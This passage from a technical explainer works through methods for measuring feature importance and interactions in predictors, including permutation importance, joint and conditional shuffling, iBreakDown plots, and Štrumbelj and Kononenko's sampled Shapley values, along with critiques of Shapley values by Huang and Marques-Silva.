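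The voting data have the same gap. The other 15 votes add almost nothing to the vote on issue 4, but this could be because they contain the same information or because they contain very little. Rerunning the analysis without issue 4 would distinguish these possibilities.

Even with all four errors, this calculation does not show that a predictor combines two variables non-additively. Two identical copies of a useful variable give e({1}) = e({2}) = e({1, 2}), so the formula returns minus the gain from one copy. As with any refitting, the result also depends on the correlation between the variables and describes a series of refitted models rather than the one in use.

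According to SAS's manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his collaborator Cutler stopped using misclassification in the shuffling measure in 2003 because it was too volatile when there were many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If shuffling cuts the true class's share of the vote from 90% to 60% in a two-class problem, the misclassification count stays the same, but the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Most software now also computes the importance for each tree and averages the results, whereas Breiman had used the votes of the whole forest.

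### Importance for a single case

Casewise (or local) importance applies the same shuffling to a single case, because an error rate for a whole data set does not explain one prediction. The lecture slides *Random Forests for Regression and Classification* define it as the share of trees that misclassify the case with the variable shuffled, minus the share that misclassify it with nothing shuffled, counting only trees for which the case is out of bag. In their example, 10% of those trees misclassify a case of class 2. The share rises to 11% after shuffling variable 1 and to 35% after shuffling the last variable, so the two casewise importances are 1 and 25 percentage points.

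For each tree where a case is out of bag, shuffling replaces the case's value of a feature with one from another case. In a forest of 1,000 trees, each case is out of bag for over 300. Casewise importance therefore approximates removing one feature by drawing its value from its marginal distribution while keeping the other features fixed. Unlike single-feature removal in EXPLAIN, it compares the trees' votes with the true class, so if the forest is wrong about a case, shuffling a feature can lower the error and make the importance negative.

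The slides use a small tree with two blood measurements, protein and alkaline phosphate, to illustrate why importance varies between cases. Alkaline phosphate affects the tree's prediction only when protein is at an intermediate level. Comparing casewise importances across patients would only hint at this interaction, because a classifier that adds up evidence and applies a cutoff also depends more on each variable when a case is near the cutoff.

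For the predictor x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1), both casewise importances are zero, just as removing one feature at a time gave both features zero contribution. Shuffling both features at once fixes this.

### Shuffling two features together

Ishwaran (2007), in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, studied the difference between a pair's joint importance and the sum of its single importances:

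A = (joint importance) − (importance of i) − (importance of j).

For OR with independent fair inputs, we can work out every value of A by hand. Assume the true class is always x₁ OR x₂, so the predictor makes no errors until we shuffle its inputs. The table gives the probability of an error after each shuffle.

| Case | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Shuffle both | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
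| (1,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |

At (1,1), only shuffling both inputs can cause an error, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by 1/4. Averaged over all four cases, the joint effect falls short of the sum by 1/8, because the other three cases outweigh (1,1). At (1,0), shuffling x₁ alone causes an error half the time, but also shuffling x₂ can change x₂ to 1 and restore the correct output. At (0,0), shuffling either input alone can cause an error, so the sum counts some errors twice.

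For a case of class 1, A is the negative of the pairwise difference D₁₂(∅), because A measures the loss from shuffling features of the full input, while D₁₂(∅) measures the gain from making features known. For a case of class 0, an increase in the output is an error, which reverses the sign again. The same sign of A therefore has opposite meanings in the two classes, and averaging A over a data set mixes them.

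The average cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. For x₁ AND x₂, A is −1/4 at (1,1) and +1/4 at (0,0), but the average importances are again 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, so A is again −1/8. This follows from a general rule for squared error, which equals misclassification error when outputs are 0 or 1. Any predictor of independent features is the sum of a constant, one term for each feature, and terms for combinations of features, where each term averages to zero over any of its features. If the predictor is accurate, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error by twice the variance of all the terms that contain it. Adding two single importances counts twice the terms that contain both features, so A is −2 times the variance of those shared terms and is never positive. This variance is 1/16 for both OR and AND.

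Ishwaran found a similar double count in trees. Shuffling was too hard to analyse mathematically, so he studied a simpler disturbance in which a case that reaches a split on the chosen variable goes left or right at random, there and at every later split. If splits on one variable lie below splits on the other, disturbing the upper variable also disturbs the lower splits, and the sum of single importances counts that damage twice. In a single tree, A therefore cannot be positive in the limit of large samples.

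He tested the idea using ordinary shuffling on simulated data with six independent variables. The outcome was 30 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 20x₁x₄ + 5x₅ plus noise, so the two interacting pairs were x₁ with x₂ and x₁ with x₄. These pairs had the most negative values of A, −7.65 and −1.43 respectively, and every other value was within 0.15 of zero. By the variance rule, a perfect predictor would give about −5.6 for x₁ and x₄. Each forest had only about 63 training cases, and the value of −1.43 suggests that it had learned only part of this interaction.

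### How correlation affects the joint measure

Forests can also produce positive values. Ishwaran describes two highly correlated variables, where half the trees use one and half use the other. Shuffling either variable damages half the trees, but shuffling both damages all of them, and the loss in accuracy can be much larger than the sum of the losses from shuffling each variable alone.

In data on New York air quality in 1973, all the sizeable values were positive. Shuffling temperature and wind speed together raised the squared error in predicting ozone by 0.706, while shuffling each separately raised it by a total of 0.600. The difference of 0.106 was about 11% of the forest's mean squared error. Temperature and solar radiation had the next largest difference, 0.061. Plots of the data showed that the effect of radiation on ozone was steeper on hot days, which supports a real interaction,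 although positive values can also arise without one.

Consider again f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose the prediction is exactly right. Shuffling either feature alone raises the mean squared error by 2. If one permutation moves both features together, the error rises by 7.2, so A is 3.2. If each feature has its own permutation, the error rises by 5.6, so A is 1.6. A is positive even though the predictor only adds its inputs, because squaring the error creates a product of the two features' changes, which does not average to zero when the features are correlated.

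Joint shuffling is therefore a simple test of whether two features can substitute for each other in a single prediction. It measures interaction more reliably when applied to the predictor's output instead of its error. The differences in output then give the pairwise difference directly, and an additive predictor is guaranteed to score zero under marginal removal.

### Shuffling within groups of similar cases

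In *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) tried to remove the influence of correlation by changing how variables are shuffled. They noted that ordinary shuffling breaks a variable's links to both the outcome and the other variables, so a high importance can reflect either link. They instead shuffled a variable only among cases with similar values of the other variables, which keeps its relation to those variables roughly intact.

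Strobl and colleagues form the groups from the cutpoints that each tree has already chosen. Every cutpoint on a conditioning variable divides the whole data set, and together the cutpoints form a grid. The method shuffles the variable of interest among the out-of-bag cases within each grid cell, records the loss in accuracy, and averages it over trees. In their experiments, they conditioned on the variables that had a correlation of at least 0.2 with the variable of interest. A finer grid controls for more but leaves fewer cases to shuffle in each cell.

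One test of the method used a linear outcome with 12 variables. The first four had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0 and correlations of 0.9 with each other. The next four were uncorrelated and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated variables. With conditional shuffling, the correlated variables with coefficients of 5 had almost the same importance as the uncorrelated ones with coefficients of −5. The correlated variables with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored higher than their uncorrelated counterparts, but by much less than with ordinary shuffling.

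Some of this bias arises while the trees are growing, so changing the shuffle afterwards cannot remove it. The algorithm chooses a tree's first split by evaluating one variable at a time, so a useless variable that is closely correlated with a useful one looks almost as good.

Conditional shuffling controls for the tested variable's dependence on the others, but it does not separate the variable's own effect from its interactions. If the outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, each bit has a conditional importance of 1/2, the same as a bit that determines the outcome by itself.

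Using conditional importances in the formula for A can make A nonzero even when the predictor has no interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are fair bits that always match, and f = x₁. Shuffling x₁ among cases with the same x₂ changes nothing, so x₁ has zero importance, and x₂ also has zero importance because the predictor ignores it. Shuffling the pair together causes an error half the time, so A is 1/2. Conditional removal causes the same problem for the pairwise difference.

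### Fixing features in sequence

Shuffling removes features from the complete input, whereas break-down plots start from the average prediction and fix features at the instance's values one by one, recording the change at each step. These changes always add up to the difference between the instance's prediction and the average, but when features interact, each change depends on the order in which the features are fixed.

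Gosiewska and Biecek's iBreakDown method, described in the online textbook chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, looks for interacting pairs before it chooses an order for the features. The method first computes the effect of fixing each feature alone, v({i}) − v(∅). It then fixes each pair and subtracts the two single effects from the joint effect. The resulting net interaction equals D_ij(∅), the pairwise difference with no other features known. Finally, the method ranks the features and pairs by the absolute size of their effects and fixes them in that order. A pair whose net interaction outranks its members' single effects enters the plot as one bar. With p features, the method computes p(p + 1)/2 effects.

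The chapter applies this to a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. The passenger is an eight-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72. The average prediction is 0.235.

| Features fixed | Expected prediction | Change from average |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | 0.379 | +0.143 |
| Class | 0.420 | +0.185 |
| Fare and class | 0.333 | +0.098 |

The net interaction is 0.098 − 0.143 − 0.185 = −0.230, which the chapter gives as −0.231 because it works from unrounded numbers. A fare of 72 is high for the ship but below the first-class median. Together, the two values indicate a cheaper first-class ticket, and the forest predicts a lower chance of survival than it does from either value alone.

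The sign of each feature's contribution depends on the order within the pair. Fare contributes +0.143 if it comes first and −0.087 if it comes second, while class contributes +0.185 if it comes first and about −0.046 if it comes second. Showing the pair as one bar avoids choosing an arbitrary order.

The order of the bars still affects their sizes. Age had the largest effect, 0.270, so the method fixed it first, and fare and class together then added only 0.039. If the pair had come first, it would have added 0.098, and age would have added 0.211. The pair's bar therefore shows what fare and class add after age is fixed, not their net interaction of −0.231 or their joint effect on the average prediction. The plot also omits an interaction of −0.164 between fare and age, because each feature can appear only once. The software described in the manual *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable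 Attributions* lets users set their own order, so two analysts can get different plots for the same prediction.

A simpler example in the chapter uses the survival records of men and boys instead of a model. The survival rate was 20.5% for all male passengers, 13.5% for those in second class, 40.7% for boys, and 91.7% for boys in second class. Conditioning on class first gives contributions of −7.0 percentage points for class and +78.2 for age, while conditioning on age first gives +20.2 for age and +51.0 for class. Adding the separate effects of class and age to the overall rate gives 33.7%, so the interaction is 91.7 − 33.7 = 58.0 points. The chapter gives 57 because it misstates the 91.7% rate as 90.7% in that calculation. The size of this interaction is very uncertain because there were only 12 boys in second class, of whom 11 survived.

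Measuring interactions with nothing else known can also miss them. In the parity problem with three relevant attributes, the effect of each attribute alone and the net interaction of each pair are zero, so the method has no basis for ordering the attributes. Whichever relevant attribute comes last receives the entire 0.5. Shuffling two of these attributes while leaving the third intact reveals their interaction, with A equal to −1/2. For x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ with independent fair inputs at (1,1,1), shuffling is the method that misses the interaction. Shuffling any two inputs has no effect because the third is still 1, while the net interaction of each pair with nothing else known is −1/8.

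The evidence on how often iBreakDown reports false interactions is somewhat concerning. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) found interactions in about 71% of the explanations in a benchmark and argues that additive explanations would oversimplify these cases. The method reported more interactions for models that contained more complex ones, as it should, but it also reported some for additive models. One possible cause is the output scale, since a model that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability. Another is random error in the estimated effects, and the textbook chapter warns that the method has no formal significance test.

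### Whether forests detect interactions or only absorb them

Researchers have often claimed that random forests uncover interactions, because a split on one variable can lead to different splits on another. In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) distinguish capturing an interaction from detecting it. A forest captures an interaction if it identifies the variables involved as useful, and detects it only if the analyst can also tell that those variables act together.

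They simulated genetic data for 1,000 people with 100 variants, each a position where people's DNA differs by one letter. Two variants could interact, five had separate effects, and 93 had no effect. The pair that could interact followed one of five patterns, from an interaction with no separate effects to separate effects with no interaction. Combining these patterns with different effect sizes, variant frequencies, forest settings and importance measures gave 800 scenarios, each repeated 100 times.

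Gini importance scores a single variable by adding up how much each split on it separates the classes. It usually ranked the interacting variants above the useless ones, while permutation importance did so less often. Both measures tended to rank variants with strong separate effects even higher, and neither can show whether a variant acts alone or with another.

Wright and colleagues then tested three measures designed for pairs. They excluded every pair that contained a useless variant, which left 21 pairs to rank in the main simulations. Even so, the measures seldom ranked the interacting pair near the top. With moderate effects and equal variant frequencies, all three ranked the pair higher when its variants had only separate effects than when they had only an interaction.

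This result is unsurprising for one of the measures, which ranks pairs by how much prediction error rises when both variables are shuffled. It doesn't subtract the rise from shuffling each one alone, so two variables with strong separate effects will score highly whether or not they interact. Ishwaran's paired importance does subtract the single effects, and it performed best. In most scenarios, it found the pair more often than the other measures did when there was only an interaction, and less often when there was none. It still failed when other variants had strong separate effects. When nearby variants were correlated, as they are in real genomes, the measures sometimes indicated an interaction where there was only correlation.

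The simulations defined interactions on the log-odds scale, while the permutation measures used prediction error. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore reflect this difference in scale, but it wouldn't explain why true interactions were so hard to find.

*SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (Winham, Colby and colleagues, 2012) found that as the number of variants grew, random forests' ability to detect interacting variants declined faster than their ability to detect variants with separate effects. In high-dimensional data, forests were no better at detecting interacting variants than logistic regressions that tested one variant at a time.

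Sometimes the forest has not learned the interaction at all. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, studied pure interactions, in which neither variable has any effect on average. One of their simulated outcomes was

Y = 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + noise,

with all variables independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For any value of x₁, the product term averages zero over x₂. A split on x₁ therefore produces two groups with the same mean outcome and appears useless, as does a split on x₂. A split on x₃ brings an immediate improvement, so the tree keeps choosing x₃ to x₆. If it did split on x₁ at 0.5, a split on x₂ would then be very useful, but the algorithm never looks two steps ahead.

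The product term accounts for about two thirds of the variance that a predictor could explain here, 0.69 out of 1.03. With 500 training cases and the best settings found for each method, ordinary forests had a mean squared error of 0.518. Interaction Forests, which can split on two variables at once, reduced it to 0.151. A method that tries a random split before each optimized one, and keeps the best combination, reached 0.195. An ordinary forest trained on a million cases still had a larger error than either alternative trained on 5,000. Interaction Forests had only a small advantage when the outcome was additive, which suggests that most of the improvement came from learning the interaction.

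Exactly pure interactions are an extreme case, and correlation between variables can help a tree choose a useful first split. Blum and colleagues still found large differences between ordinary forests and Interaction Forests in a model with correlated variables. With 30 variables, the error was 1.338 for the ordinary forest and 0.325 for Interaction Forests.

No explanation method can recover an interaction that the predictor has not learned. A pairwise difference near zero may describe an ordinary forest correctly even when the process that generated the data contains a strong interaction. An analyst studying that process should therefore also train a model that can split on two variables together and check whether it predicts better.

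## Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley estimate over all subsets

Tests of chosen features can miss an interaction in one context and find it in another, as the parity and three-way OR examples showed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid choosing a context by using every subset of features.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from the weaknesses of EXPLAIN, which removes one feature at a time. In *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances* (2008), they tested EXPLAIN extensively and proposed an alternative based on interactions. *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009) presented the refitting version, and the 2010 paper connected the method to game theory.

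### Dividing a prediction into subset terms

The method explains the change from v(∅), the average prediction, to v(N), the prediction for the instance. Let Δ(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the part of this change that occurs when only the features in S are known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko assume that every subset of features may contribute something of its own, the subset term m(W), and that Δ(S) is the sum of the terms of all subsets W of S. The empty set contributes nothing. These assumptions determine every term, starting from the smallest subsets:

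m(S) = Δ(S) − (the sum of m(W) over all subsets W smaller than S and contained in it)

The term of a single feature is the change it makes alone. The term of a pair is what remains of their joint change after subtracting the two single terms, which is the pairwise difference D_ij(∅). The term of a triple is D_ij({k}) − D_ij(∅), or how much knowing the third feature changes the interaction between the other two. Substituting the smaller terms repeatedly gives a formula without recursion:

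m(S) = Σ_{W⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|W|} Δ(W)

The last step divides each term equally among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reason that an interaction would not exist without any one of the features involved, so they are equally responsible for it. The contribution of feature i is therefore

φ_i = Σ_{W∋i} m(W)/|W|.

For x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1), the expected prediction rises from 3/4 to 1 when either or both features are known, so Δ is 1/4 for {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The terms for the single features are 1/4 each, and the pair's term is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. The features split the pair's term equally, so each receives 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. These contributions add up to the full change of 1/4, whereas removing one feature at a time gave both features zero.

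Explaining predictions on the Monks1 benchmark requires an interaction term for three features. The class is 1 if attributes 1 and 2 are equal or attribute 5 has the value 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain a neural network's prediction for an instance that meets both conditions. Changing any one attribute leaves at least one condition intact, so methods that remove one feature at a time assign every attribute a contribution of zero. The terms below are for a predictor that follows the rule exactly. Attributes 1 and 2 have three equally likely values each, attribute 5 has four, and the average prediction is 1/2.

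| Subset of attributes | Δ | Subset term m |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {5} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 5}, {2, 5} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 5} | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The pair {1, 2} has a positive term because neither attribute alone reveals whether the two are equal. The triple has a negative term because the two conditions can substitute for each other. Attributes 1 and 2 each receive 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, and attribute 5 receives 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.

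### Why the shares are Shapley values

In cooperative game theory, a group of players earns a certain amount together, each smaller group would have earned some other amount, and the problem is to divide the total fairly. If the players are features and a group S earns Δ(S), the equal shares above are the game's Shapley value. With s features in S and n in total, its usual formula is

φ_i = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [s!(n−s−1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

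The 2010 proof inserts the non-recursive formula for m into the equal shares and counts how often each Δ(S ∪ {i}) appears. It appears once for S ∪ {i} itself and once for every larger set that contains it, with alternating signs. With k = n − s − 1 features left outside, its total coefficient is

1/(s+1) − C(k,1)/(s+2) + C(k,2)/(s+3) − … ± 1/n,

where C(k,a) is the number of ways to choose a of the k features. This sum equals the integral of xˢ(1−x)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is s!k!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula. The coefficient of Δ(S) is the same with a minus sign.

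There is also a shorter argument. Suppose the features become known one at a time in random order, and each is assigned the change it causes. The term m(W) enters the total only when the last member of W becomes known, so that member is assigned all of it. Every member is equally likely to be last, so each is assigned m(W)/|W| on average. A break-down plot shows the changes for one order, while the Shapley value averages them over all n! orders.

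Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅) | The scores account for the whole difference from the average prediction |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φ_i = φ_j | Features that have the same effect in every context receive equal scores |
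| Dummy | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φ_i = 0 | A feature that never changes the expected prediction receives zero |
| Additivity | φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w) | The scores for a sum of two predictors are the sums of their separate scores |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko emphasize the first three. Efficiency puts the scores on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare across instances and models. Additivity is useful for ensembles. If a forest averages its trees' outputs, its contributions are the averages of the trees' contributions.

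The axioms govern only how to divide v, so they give no reason to prefer one removal rule over another. They also don't require a feature to receive zero just because it makes no difference to the final prediction, since the dummy axiom applies only if the feature makes no difference in any context.

### Estimating a contribution by sampling

The exact calculation requires 2ⁿ subset values, and each of these is itself an average over many inputs. The 2010 algorithm samples the contexts and the inputs together, without ever computing a subset value. To estimate the contribution of feature i to the prediction for instance x:

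1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random instance y.
3. Build an input b₁ that takes its values from x for feature i and every feature before it in the order, and from y for every feature after it.
4. Build a second input b₂ that is the same except that feature i takes its value from y.
5. Record f(b₁) − f(b₂).
6. Repeat these steps K times and average the recorded differences.

The features before i in the order are the known set, and the removed features take their values from y. Since b₁ and b₂ differ only in feature i, each recorded difference is the effect of learning i in one random context. The expected value of the average is φ_i, so any error is due to chance and shrinks as K grows.

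For feature 1 of x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1), two orders and four possible instances y give eight equally likely draws. If feature 2 comes first, both inputs have x₂ = 1, so the difference is 0. If feature 1 comes first, b₁ gives an output of 1 and b₂ is y, so the difference is 1 only when y is (0,0). One draw in eight therefore gives 1 and the rest give 0. The mean is 1/8, which equals the Shapley value, and the variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64.

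For large K, the error is approximately normal with variance σ²/K, where σ² is the variance of a single draw. Keeping the error below e with a chosen confidence takes K = z²σ²/e² draws, where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. With σ² = 7/64 and e = 0.01, this is about 7,300 draws. If the output is a probability, every difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² cannot exceed 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use this bound to calculate a worst case of about 65,000 draws per feature, regardless of the number of features.

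The 99% applies to each feature separately. With ten features and independent errors, there is about a 10% chance that at least one estimate is off by more than 0.01. The estimates also may not add up exactly to v(N) − v(∅), because each feature has its own random draws.

### Adaptive and quasi-random sampling

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's next major paper, which appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2014, makes the sampling more efficient in two ways. Adaptive sampling gives more draws to features whose differences vary more. It starts with a minimum number of draws for every feature and estimates each variance. It then gives each new draw to the feature for which σ²/K − σ²/(K+1), the expected reduction in squared error, is largest. (Another version minimizes absolute error.)

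For example, suppose two features have variances of 0.25 and 0.01, and there is time for 6,000 draws. An equal split gives a total expected squared error of 0.26/3,000, or about 0.000087. The adaptive rule allocates about 5,000 draws to the first feature and 1,000 to the second, which reduces the error to 0.00006.

The initial minimum number of draws should not be too small. In the OR example, ten draws all give zero with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. The feature's estimated variance would then be zero, and the rule would give it no more draws as long as the other feature's estimated variance was positive. Its score would stay at 0 instead of 1/8.

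Quasi-random sampling replaces ordinary random numbers with a Sobol sequence, whose points cover the space more evenly. In tests on many combinations of data sets and models, quasi-random and adaptive sampling each reduced the error for a given number of draws. Adaptive sampling helped much more, and combining the two worked best.

### A conditional definition and an independence assumption

The 2014 paper defines the subset value as the expected prediction given the known feature values, which is conditional removal. But its algorithm assumes that the features are independent, so it draws the removed values without regard to the known ones. When features are correlated, the algorithm's scores can therefore differ from those given by the definition. In the earlier example of f = x₁, only the definition gives the unused feature x₂ a nonzero score.

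Kononenko and colleagues also begin with the conditional definition, but they state the independence assumption explicitly. They also describe a model that doesn't need it, a probabilistic radial basis function network, which models the inputs of each class as a mixture of normal distributions. Deleting features from the means and covariance matrices gives the exact conditional expectation for the remaining subset, under the network's own model of the data. The network's scores may therefore differ from sampled scores for a random forest because of the removal rule as well as the model.

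### Error and running time in 2010

In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the algorithm with eight types of classifier on 23 data sets, including eight artificial ones. The first experiment used small data sets, for which they could also compute the exact contributions. About 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000 draws, every estimate was very close to the exact value. Models that had learned almost nothing needed few draws because their outputs hardly varied.

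In the second experiment, they took 50,000 draws per feature to measure the variances and running times. The largest variance was 0.44, for a data set based on the colours of a chessboard. A variance of that size requires about 29,000 draws, less than half the worst-case figure. A data set whose class was a disjunction had a maximum variance of 0.10, close to the variance of 7/64 for x₁ OR x₂.

On a laptop with a 2 GHz processor, computing an explanation with an error below 0.01 at 99% confidence was almost instant for the smaller data sets and took less than a minute for most of the larger ones. The main exception was an arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took over an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method was less suitable for models with several hundred features.

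The delay probably came more from slow individual predictions than from the number of draws. The total number of draws needed is proportional to the sum of the features' variances, which was at most 0.28 for the arrhythmia data but reached 1.62 for Monks2, which has only six features. Modern hardware would make the individual predictions faster.

A fixed error limit of 0.01 is also less useful with so many features, because if a change of 0.5 were spread evenly over 279 features, each would contribute less than 0.002. The 2014 timing tests required an error of at most 1% of each contribution's size, with 95% probability. At that accuracy, the method could explain predictions from a few dozen features in real time.

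### The experiment with 122 students

Accurate estimates may not help people, so the 2014 paper also reports an experiment with 122 computer science students. Each student received two sets of examples, one after the other. Each set had seven examples with predictions and four without, and the student had eight minutes to work out the missing predictions with pencil and paper. The second set also showed each feature's contribution to the seven known predictions.

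The experiment used two prediction tasks. One was to predict how often a cricket chirps, given its length, the humidity and the temperature, though only temperature mattered. The other was to predict the percentage of insects killed, given the type and amount of insecticide and the temperature, though temperature didn't matter. In the first variant of the experiment, 56 first-year students did the same task twice. In the second, 52 first-year and 14 fourth-year students did one task without contributions and the other with them.

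Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors, so a lower average rank means better predictions.

| Students | Task | Rank without contributions | Rank with contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-years, same task twice | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 |
| First-years, same task twice | Insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 |
| First-years, different tasks | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 |
| First-years, different tasks | Insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 |
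| Fourth-years, different tasks | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 |
| Fourth-years, different tasks | Insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 |

(The original table mislabels the first two rows, but the group sizes show which variant each belongs to.) Students did better with contributions in every comparison, and all the differences were significant at the 5% level.

Participants always saw the contributions in the second task, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The two tasks were different, so participants couldn't have improved by remembering the first, but they could have become used to the format. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely because the tasks were short and simple. A control group that did two tasks without contributions would have shown how much practice helped.

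The p-values also seem too small. The paper reports 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the students who repeated the cricket task, but a paired Wilcoxon test on 28 students can't give a value below about 4 × 10⁻⁹, even if every student improves. The test presumably counted each student's four predictions as separate observations, which overstates the evidence because one student's predictions are related. The results for the fourth-year students are the least secure, with only seven students per task and p-values of 0.049 and 0.012.

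The first-year students gained more on the cricket task, where both irrelevant features had zero contributions, so students could see which feature to use. This supports the claim that contributions help people ignore irrelevant features. The experiment didn't ask students to identify an interaction.

### Interactions inside single-feature scores

A student given only the contributions could not have reliably identified an interaction. The additive predictor f = 1/2 + x₁/4 + x₂/4, again with independent fair binary inputs, has an average prediction of 3/4, a prediction of 1 at (1,1), and contributions of 1/8 and 1/8. These numbers are the same for x₁ OR x₂, whose pair term is −1/4. The contributions include the interaction, but because it is divided equally between them, it cannot be recovered from the two scores alone.

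Interactions can disappear when contributions are averaged over instances. The 2014 paper plots the average contribution of each feature value and proves that, for independent features, it equals the average prediction with that value fixed minus the overall average. For the exclusive-or of two fair bits, both contributions are −1/4 at (1,1) and +1/4 at (1,0), so the average contribution of x₁ = 1 is zero. The plots also show the standard deviation of the underlying differences. In this example it is well above zero, which shows that x₁ matters but doesn't identify the feature it interacts with.

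Štrumbelj and Kononenko were aware of this gap. In their 2010 paper, they left for future work the problem of finding an efficient way to highlight at least the most important individual interactions.

### The objection about irrelevant features

A more fundamental criticism is that even the single-feature scores can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) made this argument using small Boolean functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the same problems occur in functions with arbitrarily many features.

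Their argument uses a logical definition of relevance. A set of known features is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

For x₁ OR x₂ at (1,0), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so {1} is the only minimal sufficient set and x₂ is irrelevant. The expected output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 1/2 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. This gives x₁ a contribution of 3/8 and x₂ a contribution of −1/8. The contribution of x₂ is nonzero because learning that x₂ = 0 lowers the expected output when x₁ is unknown.

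An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions returns 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. At (1,1,1,1), the output is 0 because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, and it would still be 0 if x₄ changed. Yet x₄ has a score of 0.17, while the other three features have scores of −0.12 each.

Conversely, a relevant feature can receive a contribution of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva's example function returns x₁ if x₃ is 0 and x₂ if x₃ is 1. At (1,1,1), the contributions are 1/8, 3/8 and 0, although x₃ belongs to the minimal sufficient set {2, 3}. The subset terms for x₃ alone and for the triple are both 0, while its term with x₁ is −1/4 and its term with x₂ is +1/4. x₃ receives half of each pair's term, and these halves cancel, so its contribution is zero even though it takes part in two interactions.

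These cases also occur beyond artificial functions. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees and found inputs for which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For classifiers built from five public data sets, the share of tested instances with this problem ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The figures for the trees count every possible combination of values equally, so they don't show how often the problem would affect real patients or fruit.

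### Replies to the objection

One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. In the medical tree, one feature records whether a patient has petechiae (small spots on the skin), and their presence alone guarantees class 1. For one patient without petechiae, the tree still predicts class 1 for other reasons. The absence of petechiae is logically irrelevant to this prediction, but it has a score of −0.14, while two relevant features have scores of only 0.04. The negative score is reasonable as a description of evidence, since learning that a patient has no petechiae makes class 1 less likely, but it would be misleading as a description of what the prediction depended on.

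Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence. The 2010 paper states that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero, and they argue that an irrelevant feature has no influence in the ordinary sense of the word. They also show that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. This is a fair criticism of the paper's wording, but it isn't a counterexample to the dummy axiom, which applies only to features that have no effect on v in any context. In the OR example, x₂ changes the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2.

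Another reply concerns their examples with more than two classes, which treat class labels as numbers. One classifier returns class 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and otherwise returns class 0, 2 or 3 depending on x₂ and x₃. At (1,0,0), averaging the labels gives contributions of about −0.04, −0.17 and −0.29, so the only relevant feature, x₁, has the contribution smallest in magnitude. But Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain the score of one chosen class. For class 1, this score depends only on x₁, which receives 1/2, and the other features receive zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) lists the use of numeric labels as a possible criticism of the earlier work. This reply doesn't apply to the Boolean examples, where the output is already the score for class 1.

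Changing the removal rule doesn't resolve the dispute either. Huang and Marques-Silva report that fixed baselines produced even more problem cases in their initial experiments, but give no detailed results.

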